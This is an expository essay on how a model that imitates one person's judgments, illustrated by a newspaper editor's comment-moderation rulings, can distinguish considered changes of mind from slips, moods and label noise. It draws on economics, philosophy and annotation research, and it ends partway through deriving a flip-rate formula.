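# Telling a considered change of mind from mood, fatigue and label noise

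## Why the same person gives different answers, and why it matters to a model of them

A model of the person is a learned model that predicts one individual's judgments, and a system may use it instead of asking that individual. Developers train it on past cases paired with the person's rulings, adjusting it until its predictions come close to those rulings. It can then predict how the person would rule on cases they have never seen. This method treats the past answers as a fixed target, but people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. When a new answer contradicts the old ones, someone must decide whether the model should follow it.

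### How such models work and why systems use them

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, built models of two doctoral students' taste in research ideas. Each student rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. The team trained a separate model on each student's ratings for 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. Given two ideas that a student had rated differently, that student's model ranked the preferred one first 77% of the time for one student and 80% for the other. Each model did nearly as well on the other student's ratings (75% in both cases), while a model of ratings by Claude Haiku, an AI system, scored 54% and 46%, close to chance. The team then froze the students' models and used each one to score an idea-writing program's output during the program's training. They collected no further ratings from the students, so the models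 could not reflect any later change in taste.

Survey researchers use a similar tool, the digital twin, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. They grade a twin against how consistently the person answers when asked the same questions again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews two projects whose twins score about 86% and 88% by this measure.

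Newspapers use a model mostly because moderators' time is short. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, 14 moderators did that work in 2017, and the paper could open only a tenth of its stories to comments. *Keeping the conversation clean* reports that the Financial Times closed some threads because it had too few moderators, before it turned to a tool trained on 200,000 real comments. At the New York Times, a model trained on the moderators' past decisions estimates the probability that the team would reject each new comment (Rajadesingan, 2026, *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*). The moderators then review samples from different parts of the probability range.

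Now suppose the model follows one editor instead of a team. For years this editor has ruled that comments mocking a politician's looks are acceptable, but this afternoon the editor rules one unacceptable.

### Five explanations of one changed ruling

The dullest explanation is a slip. The editor misread the comment or pressed the wrong button, and would take the ruling back on noticing.

The comment may also have been a close call. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants' answers were least consistent when their own weighting of the patients' features rated the two almost equally. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, which suggests difficulty more than carelessness.

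A person's primary label is the answer they would give most often if asked the same question many times with no memory of their earlier answers. The term comes from Gordon and colleagues, and *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes it as an annotator's stable opinion. The flip rate is the probability that a single answer differs from the primary label. Self-agreement, called intra-annotator agreement in the research literature, is how often a person gives the same answer when they see the same item again. If the flip rate is 10% and answers are independent, two answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because they agree when both match the primary label or both differ from it.

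Label noise is variation in a person's recorded answers that reflects neither a lasting view nor an identifiable state. It includes slips and wavering on close calls. Some variation only looks like noise. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert label the same three Sumerian myths in runs months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, going through much the same labels in each run but starting one step apart. A simple count of changed labels would have missed this pattern, though it comes from only one reader.

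The editor may also have been tired, or angry about something else. A transient state is a passing condition, such as a mood, tiredness or hunger, that shifts judgments while it lasts. Since a state usually outlasts one answer, it can produce a session effect, a shift that many answers in one sitting share and that disappears by the next sitting. Latent state-trait theory, which *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises, splits behaviour into a stable trait, a state that belongs to the situation, and measurement error. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses much the same idea as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) the response to the situation X, and ε noise. This formula has no separate term for a lasting change of view, which would be a change in τ.

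The editor's standard may really have changed, perhaps after letters from readers with facial disfigurements. A considered change is one a person makes for reasons and stands by when they look at both answers in good conditions. Philosophers disagree about which conditions are good enough; an idealized preference is what the person would want with full information, calm and time to reflect. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and four of them changed an opinion during the conversation. Judging examples can also shift a person's standard, which is called concept evolution. A standard can also drift without the person noticing, and such a change may last without being considered.

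Two more terms describe how answers change in surveys that return to the same people over the years. Active updating means that changes in a person's answers carry over to later surveys. A settled disposition is a stable tendency to answer a question one way, with temporary variation in single answers.

Finally, a person's standard may stay the same while the question changes. In *I am a community journalist*, the head of community at the Austrian newspaper Krone said, "Yesterday, one word was fine and today it's an insult." The same rule against insults now covers that word because its meaning has changed. A new purpose can also change the question, for instance if the newspaper starts reprinting comments in an edition for schools. In the kidney interviews, six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change the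 decision. When the question changes, the old ruling is still right for the old question, and the model needs information about the new fact or purpose more than it needs a new opinion.

The explanations differ in what they predict about the editor's next answers.

| Explanation | Same comment, ten minutes later | Same comment, a calm day next week | Other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Acceptable | Acceptable | No change |
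| Close call | Could go either way | Could go either way, with a lean to the primary label | Others near the line waver too |
| Tired or angry hour | Probably unacceptable | Acceptable | Stricter rulings throughout the sitting, perhaps on unrelated kinds |
| Changed standard | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Stricter wherever the new reason applies |
| Changed question | Unacceptable | Unacceptable while the new fact or purpose holds | Changed only where the new fact or purpose matters |

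Asking the editor again immediately will therefore catch a slip but little else. Years of identical rulings also make it less likely that this was a close call, unless today's comment is nastier than the earlier ones and so closer to the editor's threshold.

### Copying moods and going stale

A model that follows every new answer copies noise and moods, while one that follows none keeps enforcing views the person has given up. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) measured both errors in assistants that keep a memory of their user. A memory that favoured the most recent statements acted on 85.7% of genuine changes of preference, but also on 41.2% of the sarcastic remarks, typos and weak hints it should have ignored. An assistant with no memory of the user made neither kind of update. The paper's own system, which compares each new statement with the history and asks the user about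 unclear cases, followed 83.5% of genuine changes and 8.9% of the false ones. So, at least on this test, a system can avoid most false updates while missing few additional genuine ones. Language models wrote the test conversations, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for forecasting how often a real assistant will err.

Even capable models often rely on a user's outdated preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models six-month conversation histories of simulated users, some of whom had a life event that changed a preference. These users mentioned the event but not the new preference, and the old preference was one of five possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer the newest Claude model, scored highest, at 52.8%. The score is low partly because a filter kept only hard questions. The errors are more telling, because when wrong,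 all 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models.

The same project followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. After 17.5% of the planned events that had happened or were under way, at least two of six related preferences moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. The comparison used only one rating before the event and one after, so some of that movement may be noise.

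*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user called Kate. On the first day she asks for Coke. On the second she is sleepy and corrects the assistant, saying she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third the assistant brings tea and learns that she now wants coffee. The paper proves that once preferences shift, an assistant that never accepts corrections after acting will make mistakes in proportion to the number of requests, while one that updates after the first error following each shift will make at most about one mistake per shift. The proof assumes that a correction reveals what the user really prefers. If some corrections are slips, the second assistant will treat each slip as a new preference.

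Kate's tea also shows that a transient state is sometimes worth remembering. An assistant that serves drinks should remember what she likes when she is sleepy, but a moderation model should not learn what an editor rejects when angry and apply that on the editor's bad days. Even with personal assistants, users differ about what is worth keeping. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, preferred that the system not retain a temporary mood, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough".

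How much evidence a model should need before following an editor's changed answer depends on how harmful each possible error is. Let p be the probability that the change will last, N the harm from following a passing answer, and S the harm from ignoring a lasting one. The average harm is (1 − p)N from following the change and pS from ignoring it, so the model should follow it when p is greater than N/(N + S). This threshold is 50% if the errors are equally harmful, 20% if ignoring a lasting change is four times as harmful as following a passing one, and 80% if the reverse is true.

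For the editor, how much harm each mistake does depends on what the model is used for. If it only sorts comments for a human to read, either mistake does little harm, because the human will see the comment anyway. If it rejects comments by itself, the editor's labels from one bad afternoon could silence every reader who makes the same kind of joke, until somebody complains. If the comments abuse private individuals, leaving them up may be the worse mistake. Boerstler and colleagues similarly point out that wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit does little harm, but a kidney should not go to one patient over another because of a temporary mood.

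### Why one changed answer is not enough

The afternoon's ruling alone proves little about whether the editor's standard has changed. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that there was a 5% chance the standard had changed since the last such comment, and that the flip rate is 10% under both the old standard and the new. A ruling of "unacceptable" then has probability 0.9 if the standard changed and 0.1 if it did not, so Bayes' rule gives a 32% chance that it changed. The same ruling would give 72% on an easier kind of comment with a flip rate of 2%, but only 11% on a borderline one with a flip rate of 30%. At the original flip rate of 10%, a second "unacceptable" on another day raises the 32% to 81%. A second one ten minutes later adds much less, because the same bad mood could have caused both.

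Collecting more answers of the wrong kind does not show why answers differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for disagreement between annotators. Suppose many anonymous annotators each answer a yes-or-no question once, and half say yes. They might all be answering at random, half might firmly believe each answer, or none might have a view but the form makes them choose. The data look the same in all three cases, however many annotators take part. Asking the same annotators twice separates firm believers, who never contradict themselves, from those answering at random, who do so half the time. Adding a "neither" option identifies the people with no view.

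The same argument applies to a single editor if we compare sittings instead of annotators. Rulings made in one sitting share a mood, which may change by the next. If rulings disagree more between sittings than within them, something about the editor or the question differed between sittings. The cause could still be a different mood, a new standard or a new purpose.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked just over 400 participants to choose which patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions. Nearly half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. This could be due to mental fatigue, which a model should ignore, or to people working out what mattered to them, which a model should follow. The researchers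 could not tell which it was from the choices alone.

The team also trained a separate model on each participant's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. In the least stable group, errors also grew with distance from the training session in three of four tests. Steady random noise would produce about the same error rate at any distance, so this growth suggests that some aspect of these people's judgments was changing.

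Deciding whether to follow the editor takes evidence beyond a single ruling. Repeating the question over several days shows whether the new answer comes back. Records of conditions (the hour, the length of the shift, what the editor had just been reading) show whether other rulings in the same sitting moved too. The editor's own account is the most direct way to tell a new standard from a new question, but it is also the least neutral. An editor who has to explain a ruling may change it on the spot, as four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews did.

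## Choosing the standard: actual choices or choices endorsed on reflection

An answer is noise only relative to a target, the answer we want the model to learn. Suppose the editor has ruled ten times on much the same joke about a politician's looks, answering "acceptable" six times, then "unacceptable", "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "unacceptable". If the target is the latest choice, this record contains no noise, because each ruling was right until the next one replaced it. If the target is the most frequent choice, the three "unacceptable" rulings are noise. If the target is the ruling the editor would endorse on reflection, and that ruling is "unacceptable", the seven "acceptable" rulings are noise. A developer who reports that 30% of the editor's labels are wrong has therefore picked a standard, perhaps without noticing.

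### Taking choices at face value

Economists have long used people's actual choices as the standard. On the revealed-preference view, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, a person prefers x to y if they choose x when they could have had y. Analysts can observe choices, but not what a person would have wanted in better conditions. The view also keeps analysts from second-guessing people, which Thoma (2020) counts as a liberal merit because it shows humility about where other people's interests lie.

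Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that the view that actual choices set the standard can be read in two ways. Choices may matter because they reveal what a person is really after, or they may deserve respect simply because the person made them. On the second reading, a model of the editor needs no theory of why the editor rejects a comment.

Neither reading determines what the model should do when a person's choices conflict, because the standard theory assumes that those choices are consistent. A developer who wants to respect the editor's choices still has to decide which ones to follow.

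The best argument for using the editor's latest choice as the standard is that people are entitled to change their minds without explaining themselves. The editor is in charge of the comments, and a model that waits for reasons before following a decision takes away some of that authority. The drawback is that the model would also follow a mistaken choice until somebody corrected it. Under this standard, the model would start rejecting jokes about politicians' looks this afternoon.

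Using the editor's most frequent choice, which is close to the primary label, protects the model from slips but also gives weight to the editor's past views. After 50 rulings of "acceptable", an editor with a new standard would have to rule "unacceptable" 51 times before the majority switched, unless the developer gave older rulings less weight. This afternoon's ruling would have no effect on the model, and if the change was real, the editor's new rulings would continue to have no effect for months.

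### Setting aside choices made in suspect conditions

Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the standard but do not count every choice. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances, such as which option is listed first, that may affect the choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf should treat as irrelevant. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Where choices conflict, the theory leaves the options unranked.

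This rule is severe for repeated labels. If an editor rules on the same comment 200 times and calls it "unacceptable" only once, the rule treats the editor's view as ambiguous, just as it would if the rulings were split evenly. The paper proves that its criterion approaches the ordinary one as a person's choices approach those of a perfectly consistent chooser. But the theorem requires every choice to be close, and a yes-or-no ruling either matches the consistent chooser's or is its opposite, so the theorem does not help with rare flips.

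To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices made in suspect situations, where the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through a lapse of attention or memory or a wrong forecast of the consequences. They count such a choice as a mistake if the person's choices in other situations contradict it. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wanted to be hit. Evidence other than choices, such as a quick test of what the person knew, can show that a situation was suspect, but whether the choice was a mistake must be judged from the person's other choices.

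Under this standard, the model would drop the afternoon's ruling if the editor had misread the comment or had been too tired to notice that the commenter was quoting someone else to object. Anger alone would not be enough, because an editor who read every word and found the joke vile still understood the options. The developer would need evidence that anger had made the editor miss something.

The theory also helps explain why a mood should count in some decisions and not in others. It separates conditions that belong to the outcome, which stay the same whoever decides, from conditions that belong to the act of choosing, which change when somebody else takes over the decision. The colour of a car belongs to the outcome, and Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger and moods the same way when they affect what an outcome is like for the person. Kate, the user who wanted tea when sleepy, would drink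 the tea while she was sleepy, so her sleepiness was part of what she was choosing. Readers do not experience a comment in the editor's mood, so that mood belongs to the act of choosing and is gone when the model decides instead.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that if the developer asks the editor which ruling should count, the answer is just one more choice. Ranking that choice above the others takes an argument that choices cannot supply, and asking the editor to choose the ranking too would raise the same problem again, with no natural place to stop. The editor's situation when answering also matters. An editor who is calm when asked whether calm rulings should outrank angry ones is judging from one of the two states being compared.

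### What the editor would endorse on reflection

Philosophers have offered reasons for ranking some judgments above others. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), Rawls compares describing a person's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. Judgments are evidence of an underlying ability, and a speaker who garbles a sentence when exhausted has not forgotten the language. Rawls would set aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest "considered judgments", made where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reduces the conditions to three: the person is able to judge correctly, is in circumstances that allow it, and wants to.

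Rawls's earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), guards against haste, which is not on that list, by requiring a careful inquiry into the facts and a hearing for everyone concerned. It also requires the judge to feel certain and have nothing to fear or gain from the decision. The case must be real, competent judges must decide similar cases the same way at other times, and the judge must not work out the answer from ethical principles.

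Several of these conditions would harm a model of one person. Excluding hypothetical cases would throw out every answer in the kidney studies. Rawls barred conscious use of principles so that he could test principles against the judgments without arguing in a circle, but a newspaper wants its editor to apply its rules. Requiring stability would count against any new standard when it is first adopted, because it is bound to conflict with earlier rulings. Discarding hesitant rulings would remove the close calls, which carry the most information about where the editor's threshold lies.

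The conditions on fear, upset, personal stake and careful reading transfer well. A model that followed them would ignore the afternoon's ruling if the editor was furious or worried about the politician's lawyers, and would wait for a ruling made in better conditions. It would set aside more judgments than Bernheim and Rangel's model, because being upset disqualifies a judgment even if the person missed nothing.

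Rawls allows people to revise their considered judgments when they meet a principle that makes sense of most of what they believe. He calls the state they reach after weighing the rival principles "reflective equilibrium". An editor who has always rejected jokes about private citizens' looks but allowed them about politicians might decide in this way that politicians deserve the same protection. That would be a considered change, and the model should follow it even though it overturns years of calm, careful rulings. But Rawls leaves open whether there is only one such equilibrium, and whether it depends on where a person starts or how their reflection proceeds. The editor may therefore be able to reach several views on reflection.

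Richard Brandt described the better conditions more ambitiously. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. To apply this test, the developer would ask whether the editor's wish to reject the joke survives both the letters from readers with disfigurements and a reminder of what political satire has achieved. If the wish survives, the model should follow the new ruling.

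Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account drinking them is good for him. Such theories are called ideal-adviser theories, because the improved person advises the actual one instead of setting an example.

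Michael Smith shows why the difference matters in *Internal Reasons* (1995), using the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racket if he got that close, so the best advice is to leave. An ideal adviser might likewise tell an angry editor to hand the queue to a colleague. This is good advice, but the developer can't use it as a label because it doesn't settle whether the joke is acceptable. The developer should instead ask how the adviser would want the model to rule, given that the model will not be angry.

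*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to aim a future AI system at the wishes we would have if we knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). The proposal looks for wishes that converge across humanity, but it rests on a distinction between decision and volition that also applies to one person. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B, so handing him box A does not help him.

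Using the choices an editor would endorse on reflection works well when the editor has made a factual error. If the editor rejects a comment because they think it mocks a burn scar, but it actually mocks a haircut, the model should learn that jokes about haircuts are acceptable. Using the choices of "the people we wished we were" is much riskier. If an editor wishes to be more tolerant, the model could end up more tolerant than any ruling the editor has ever made, and no record of rulings could show whether it had gone too far.

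### Objections to the idealized editor

Economists have a similar debate about correcting people's choices. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

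One of their cases is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. The hour of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but the result does not show whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake. Similarly, a difference between the editor's morning and afternoon rulings does not show that the afternoon ruling is wrong.

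Infante and colleagues then ask what would be left if someone removed every error. In their example, an ordinary man named Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that knowledge still gives him no reason to rank one above the other, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front. A rested and fully informed editor might be in the same position on a close call. If so, the editor's wavering would not be noise, because there would be no hidden answer for it to obscure.

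*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Correcting choices so that they fit together doesn't require believing in a perfect reasoner inside the person. This answers the complaint about psychology, but the practical difficulty remains, because there is usually more than one way to make attitudes fit. An editor who allows jokes about politicians' looks but bans jokes about private citizens' looks could tighten the first rule or relax the second.

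Reflection sometimes settles such a conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between gambles broke the axioms of rational choice he had defended. He described the gambles to himself differently, reversed one choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues agree that he reached a view he could accept, but see no reason to think it was the only correct one.

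They suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by area may have to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others none, and can do so without believing that everyone really has one home. Moderation software likewise needs one label for each comment. The developer may choose it by majority or some other rule, as long as nobody later mistakes it for the editor's real opinion. This seems right for close calls, but it is less satisfactory for a misread comment, where the editor does have a view and the recorded label is wrong.

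A related objection is that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students given a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to say which figure is the true one. If the editor's rulings are also constructed when requested, the editor may have no stored opinion for the model to copy.

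Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that people construct their preferences, but think they build them from their reasons and values, which last longer. They divide a decision into three stages: a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then acts. The editor might judge how cruel a joke is and how much of a political point it makes, weigh the two, and press a button. A changed ruling could come from any of these stages. The editor may have seen a cruelty in this joke that earlier ones lacked, started giving cruelty more weight, or pressed the wrong button. Only a change in the weights counts as a new standard here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal the concepts behind them. The model may therefore need the editor's reasons as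 well as the labels.

Some people will object that calm is not always the best condition for judging. Suppose the editor has spent the morning at the funeral of a friend who lived with a facial disfigurement. In grief, the editor may see what such jokes do to people, which years of routine had made easy to overlook. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about choices over time. Some trust the choice a person makes in advance, free from temptation, while others think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance.

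The best reply is that reflection is different from calm. The editor can review the ruling a week later and keep what they noticed while grieving. So strong emotion is a reason to postpone following a ruling, but a poor reason to delete it. This reply assumes that the editor, once calm, still remembers what they noticed. If the memory has faded, they will favour the view they held before the ruling, whether or not it was better, so a note of their reasons, written at the time, is valuable.

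Critics doubt that an ideal adviser could exist or would deserve to be heard. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), questions whether one person could know first-hand all the lives they would need to compare, since some experiences are possible only for people who have not had certain others. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that acquiring all this knowledge could change someone so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept the advice. For example, an editor who knew first-hand what it is like to be a mocked politician, a censored satirist and a bullied child might no longer be the same editor in any useful sense.

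These objections are strong against full information but much weaker against small improvements. A developer can correct a misreading, supply a missing fact and wait until the editor has slept. The editor is plainly still the same person, and the developer can consult them instead of imagining an improved version. A rested editor may still be prejudiced, which would matter if the aim were to find the morally right ruling, but a model of the person is only meant to predict what this editor stands by.

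### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what an editor wants from where the editor goes wrong. A developer therefore can't avoid the philosophical question of which standard to use just by collecting more of the editor's choices.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The policy π is what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the observer knows π completely and has to work out p and R from it alone, so further observation cannot help. Yet for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward,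 because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. Here is what each would mean for the editor:

| What the editor wants | How the editor acts on it | In plain words |
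|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reward is 0 everywhere) | Produces π regardless | The editor rules by reflex |
| Exactly the rulings made (reward 1 for each, 0 for any other) | Picks the highest reward | The editor never errs, and meant every slip |
| Anything but the rulings made (reward −1 for each, 0 for any other) | Picks the lowest reward | The editor gets every ruling wrong |

Any explanation must contain enough information to generate π, and each of these needs only a few more instructions than that. We can also turn a sensible explanation into an absurd one by reversing both what the editor wants and how the planner responds to wants. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The paper also argues,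 but does not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's many biases is.

The same problem arises with changes of mind. Suppose the editor always thinks the joke is acceptable, but a random 10% of the answers are wrong. Now suppose instead that the editor never answers wrongly but forms a new view each day, and on a random 10% of days sincerely finds the joke unacceptable. With one ruling a day, any particular series of n rulings, k of them "unacceptable", has probability 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ in both cases. For six rulings with only the fourth "unacceptable", that is about 6%. No record of rulings, however long, can therefore distinguish a fixed view with noise from a changing view without it. An editor who always finds the joke unacceptable but answers wrongly 90% of the time would also fit every record equally well.

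The order of the rulings is of limited help. If the "unacceptable" rulings come in runs of several days, independent slips don't explain them well, because something must have persisted. But a bad mood lasting several days, with the underlying view unchanged, produces the same runs as a view held for several days. The record shows how long the shift lasted, but someone still has to decide whether to call it a mood or an opinion.

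### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer cannot get these from data. People rely on them whenever they judge that a friend did not mean something, and the friend's other friends often agree with that judgement.

Two modest assumptions are that the editor's answers match their view more often than not, and that their views usually last longer than their moods. The first rules out an editor whose answers are wrong 90% of the time, and the second rules out one whose views change daily.

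The probability that a view has changed depends heavily on how strongly we hold the second assumption. Suppose the editor's view was "acceptable", and the next two rulings, on different days, are "unacceptable" and then "acceptable". If the view has a 5% chance of switching between rulings and the flip rate is 10%, the probability that the view had changed by the time of the "unacceptable" ruling is 7%. If the view has a 30% chance of switching and the flip rate is 1%, the probability is 95%. These rates are invented. A long record could show which pair of rates fits the editor better, but only if we assume that whatever persists is a view.

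Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a more general assumption, resource rationality, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It holds that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so their errors should look like shortcuts, and a decision made after longer thought deserves more weight. This fits slips well, since a ruling made in two seconds at the end of a long queue is weak evidence. But a long pause can also mean that the case is hard, and a model that trusted slow answers most could end up favouring untypical ones, like those that Boerstler and colleagues' participants gave on controversial pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

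The editor's own account can also break the tie if we assume that people judge their own mistakes fairly well, but this assumption has limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Such an account is better evidence than another label without an explanation, but it can still be wrong.

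Removing errors does not settle every case, because the editor's informed view sometimes changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes that come from learning or reasoning, which leave the later view better informed, from changes that come from drift, an act of will or adaptation to circumstances, which may not. An editor who reads abuse all day, for example, may come to tolerate it. Endorsement on reflection cannot catch this kind of change, because an editor asked to compare the old and new rulings would judge both by the blunted standard and may well stand by the new ones.

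They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the system's role, instead of treating one person's preferences as the final target. For a moderation model, these standards would include the newspaper's published rules, which stay the same when the editor's judgment drifts. However, the rules cannot replace the editor, because the newspaper wanted a model of this editor for cases that the rules don't cover or address only vaguely. It makes more sense to let the rules limit which changes the model may follow and the editor's judgment decide within those limits.

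A workable target for the moderation model is then the ruling this editor would stand by, acting as editor of this newspaper, after reading the comment properly, when rested, aware of the relevant facts and without a personal stake. A newspaper can arrange these conditions, unlike full information. If the editor still wavers under them, the developer can use the most frequent ruling as a regularised label and mark the case as a close call. This afternoon's ruling would not change the model yet. It would stay on file, with any reasons the editor gave, until the editor had reviewed the comment again under these conditions.

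Other uses justify other targets. A music player can follow the listener's latest choice, because a wrong song does little harm and the song is meant to suit the listener's present mood.

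## Measuring how often a person contradicts themselves

So far the editor's flip rate has been a guess. The newspaper can measure it by slipping comments the editor has already ruled on back into the queue and counting how often the second ruling differs from the first. It can then use the rate to judge how much weight to give one surprising ruling and how accurate any model of the editor could appear.

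Few teams that collect human judgments measure how often annotators agree with themselves, and those that leave this out are in effect assuming the rate is 100%. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported the rate.

### Running a blind repeat test

A random sample of the queue shows how often the editor contradicts an earlier decision on an ordinary day, but most of those comments will be easy. The newspaper therefore also needs a sample of comments close to the editor's threshold, and it should report the two results separately. Abercrombie and colleagues repeated only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their figures describe hard cases. In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients, hidden among dozens of other pairs.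 They expected almost everyone to agree on three of the six and opinion to be divided on the other three.

Some datasets contain repeated items without anyone having to add them. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which are so formulaic that the same phrases recurred weeks or months later. The annotator had no record of the earlier decisions and still chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. Comment sections also contain natural repeats, because readers paste the same joke under many stories. But the story can change what the joke means, so the same joke under an obituary counts as a new case.

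The interval matters because an editor who sees a comment again after ten minutes may remember the earlier ruling and repeat it, in which case the test measures memory. Most of the papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review that gave an interval repeated items within one session. Two papers compared intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from one week to a month, and both found that people contradicted themselves more as the gap grew. Either fading memory or real change could explain this, so no interval is free of both problems. Abercrombie and colleagues settled on two weeks, which seems a sensible default. Adding some repeats after two months would show whether disagreement keeps rising once the editor has probably forgotten most of the comments.

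Disguising a repeated case also makes it harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the two patients between left and right and shuffled the order in which their features appeared. A newspaper can't shuffle the words of a comment, but it can change details the editor is supposed to ignore, such as the username, the time of posting and the neighbouring comments. Replacing the politician's name is riskier, since the editor may have good reasons to treat two politicians differently.

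The editor should not see the earlier ruling either. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) showed 13 people their own earlier choices between pairs of screen designs, asked for a reason and let them revise. The participants kept 92.7% of their choices, even though these pairs had split the original participants almost evenly. Some may have kept a choice because it was in front of them, so this figure measures how often people defend an answer and may overstate how often they would give it again without seeing it.

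### From self-agreement to the flip rate

When two rulings on a comment differ, at least one of them is a departure from the primary label, but we can't tell which. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, show how to work back from the share of disagreements to the flip rate. If p is the flip rate, two independent rulings differ when the first is a flip and the second is not, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the self-disagreement rate is

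r = 2p(1 − p).

This is a quadratic equation, 2p² − 2p + r = 0, with two solutions that add up to 1. The primary label is by definition the more frequent answer, so p must be the smaller one:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

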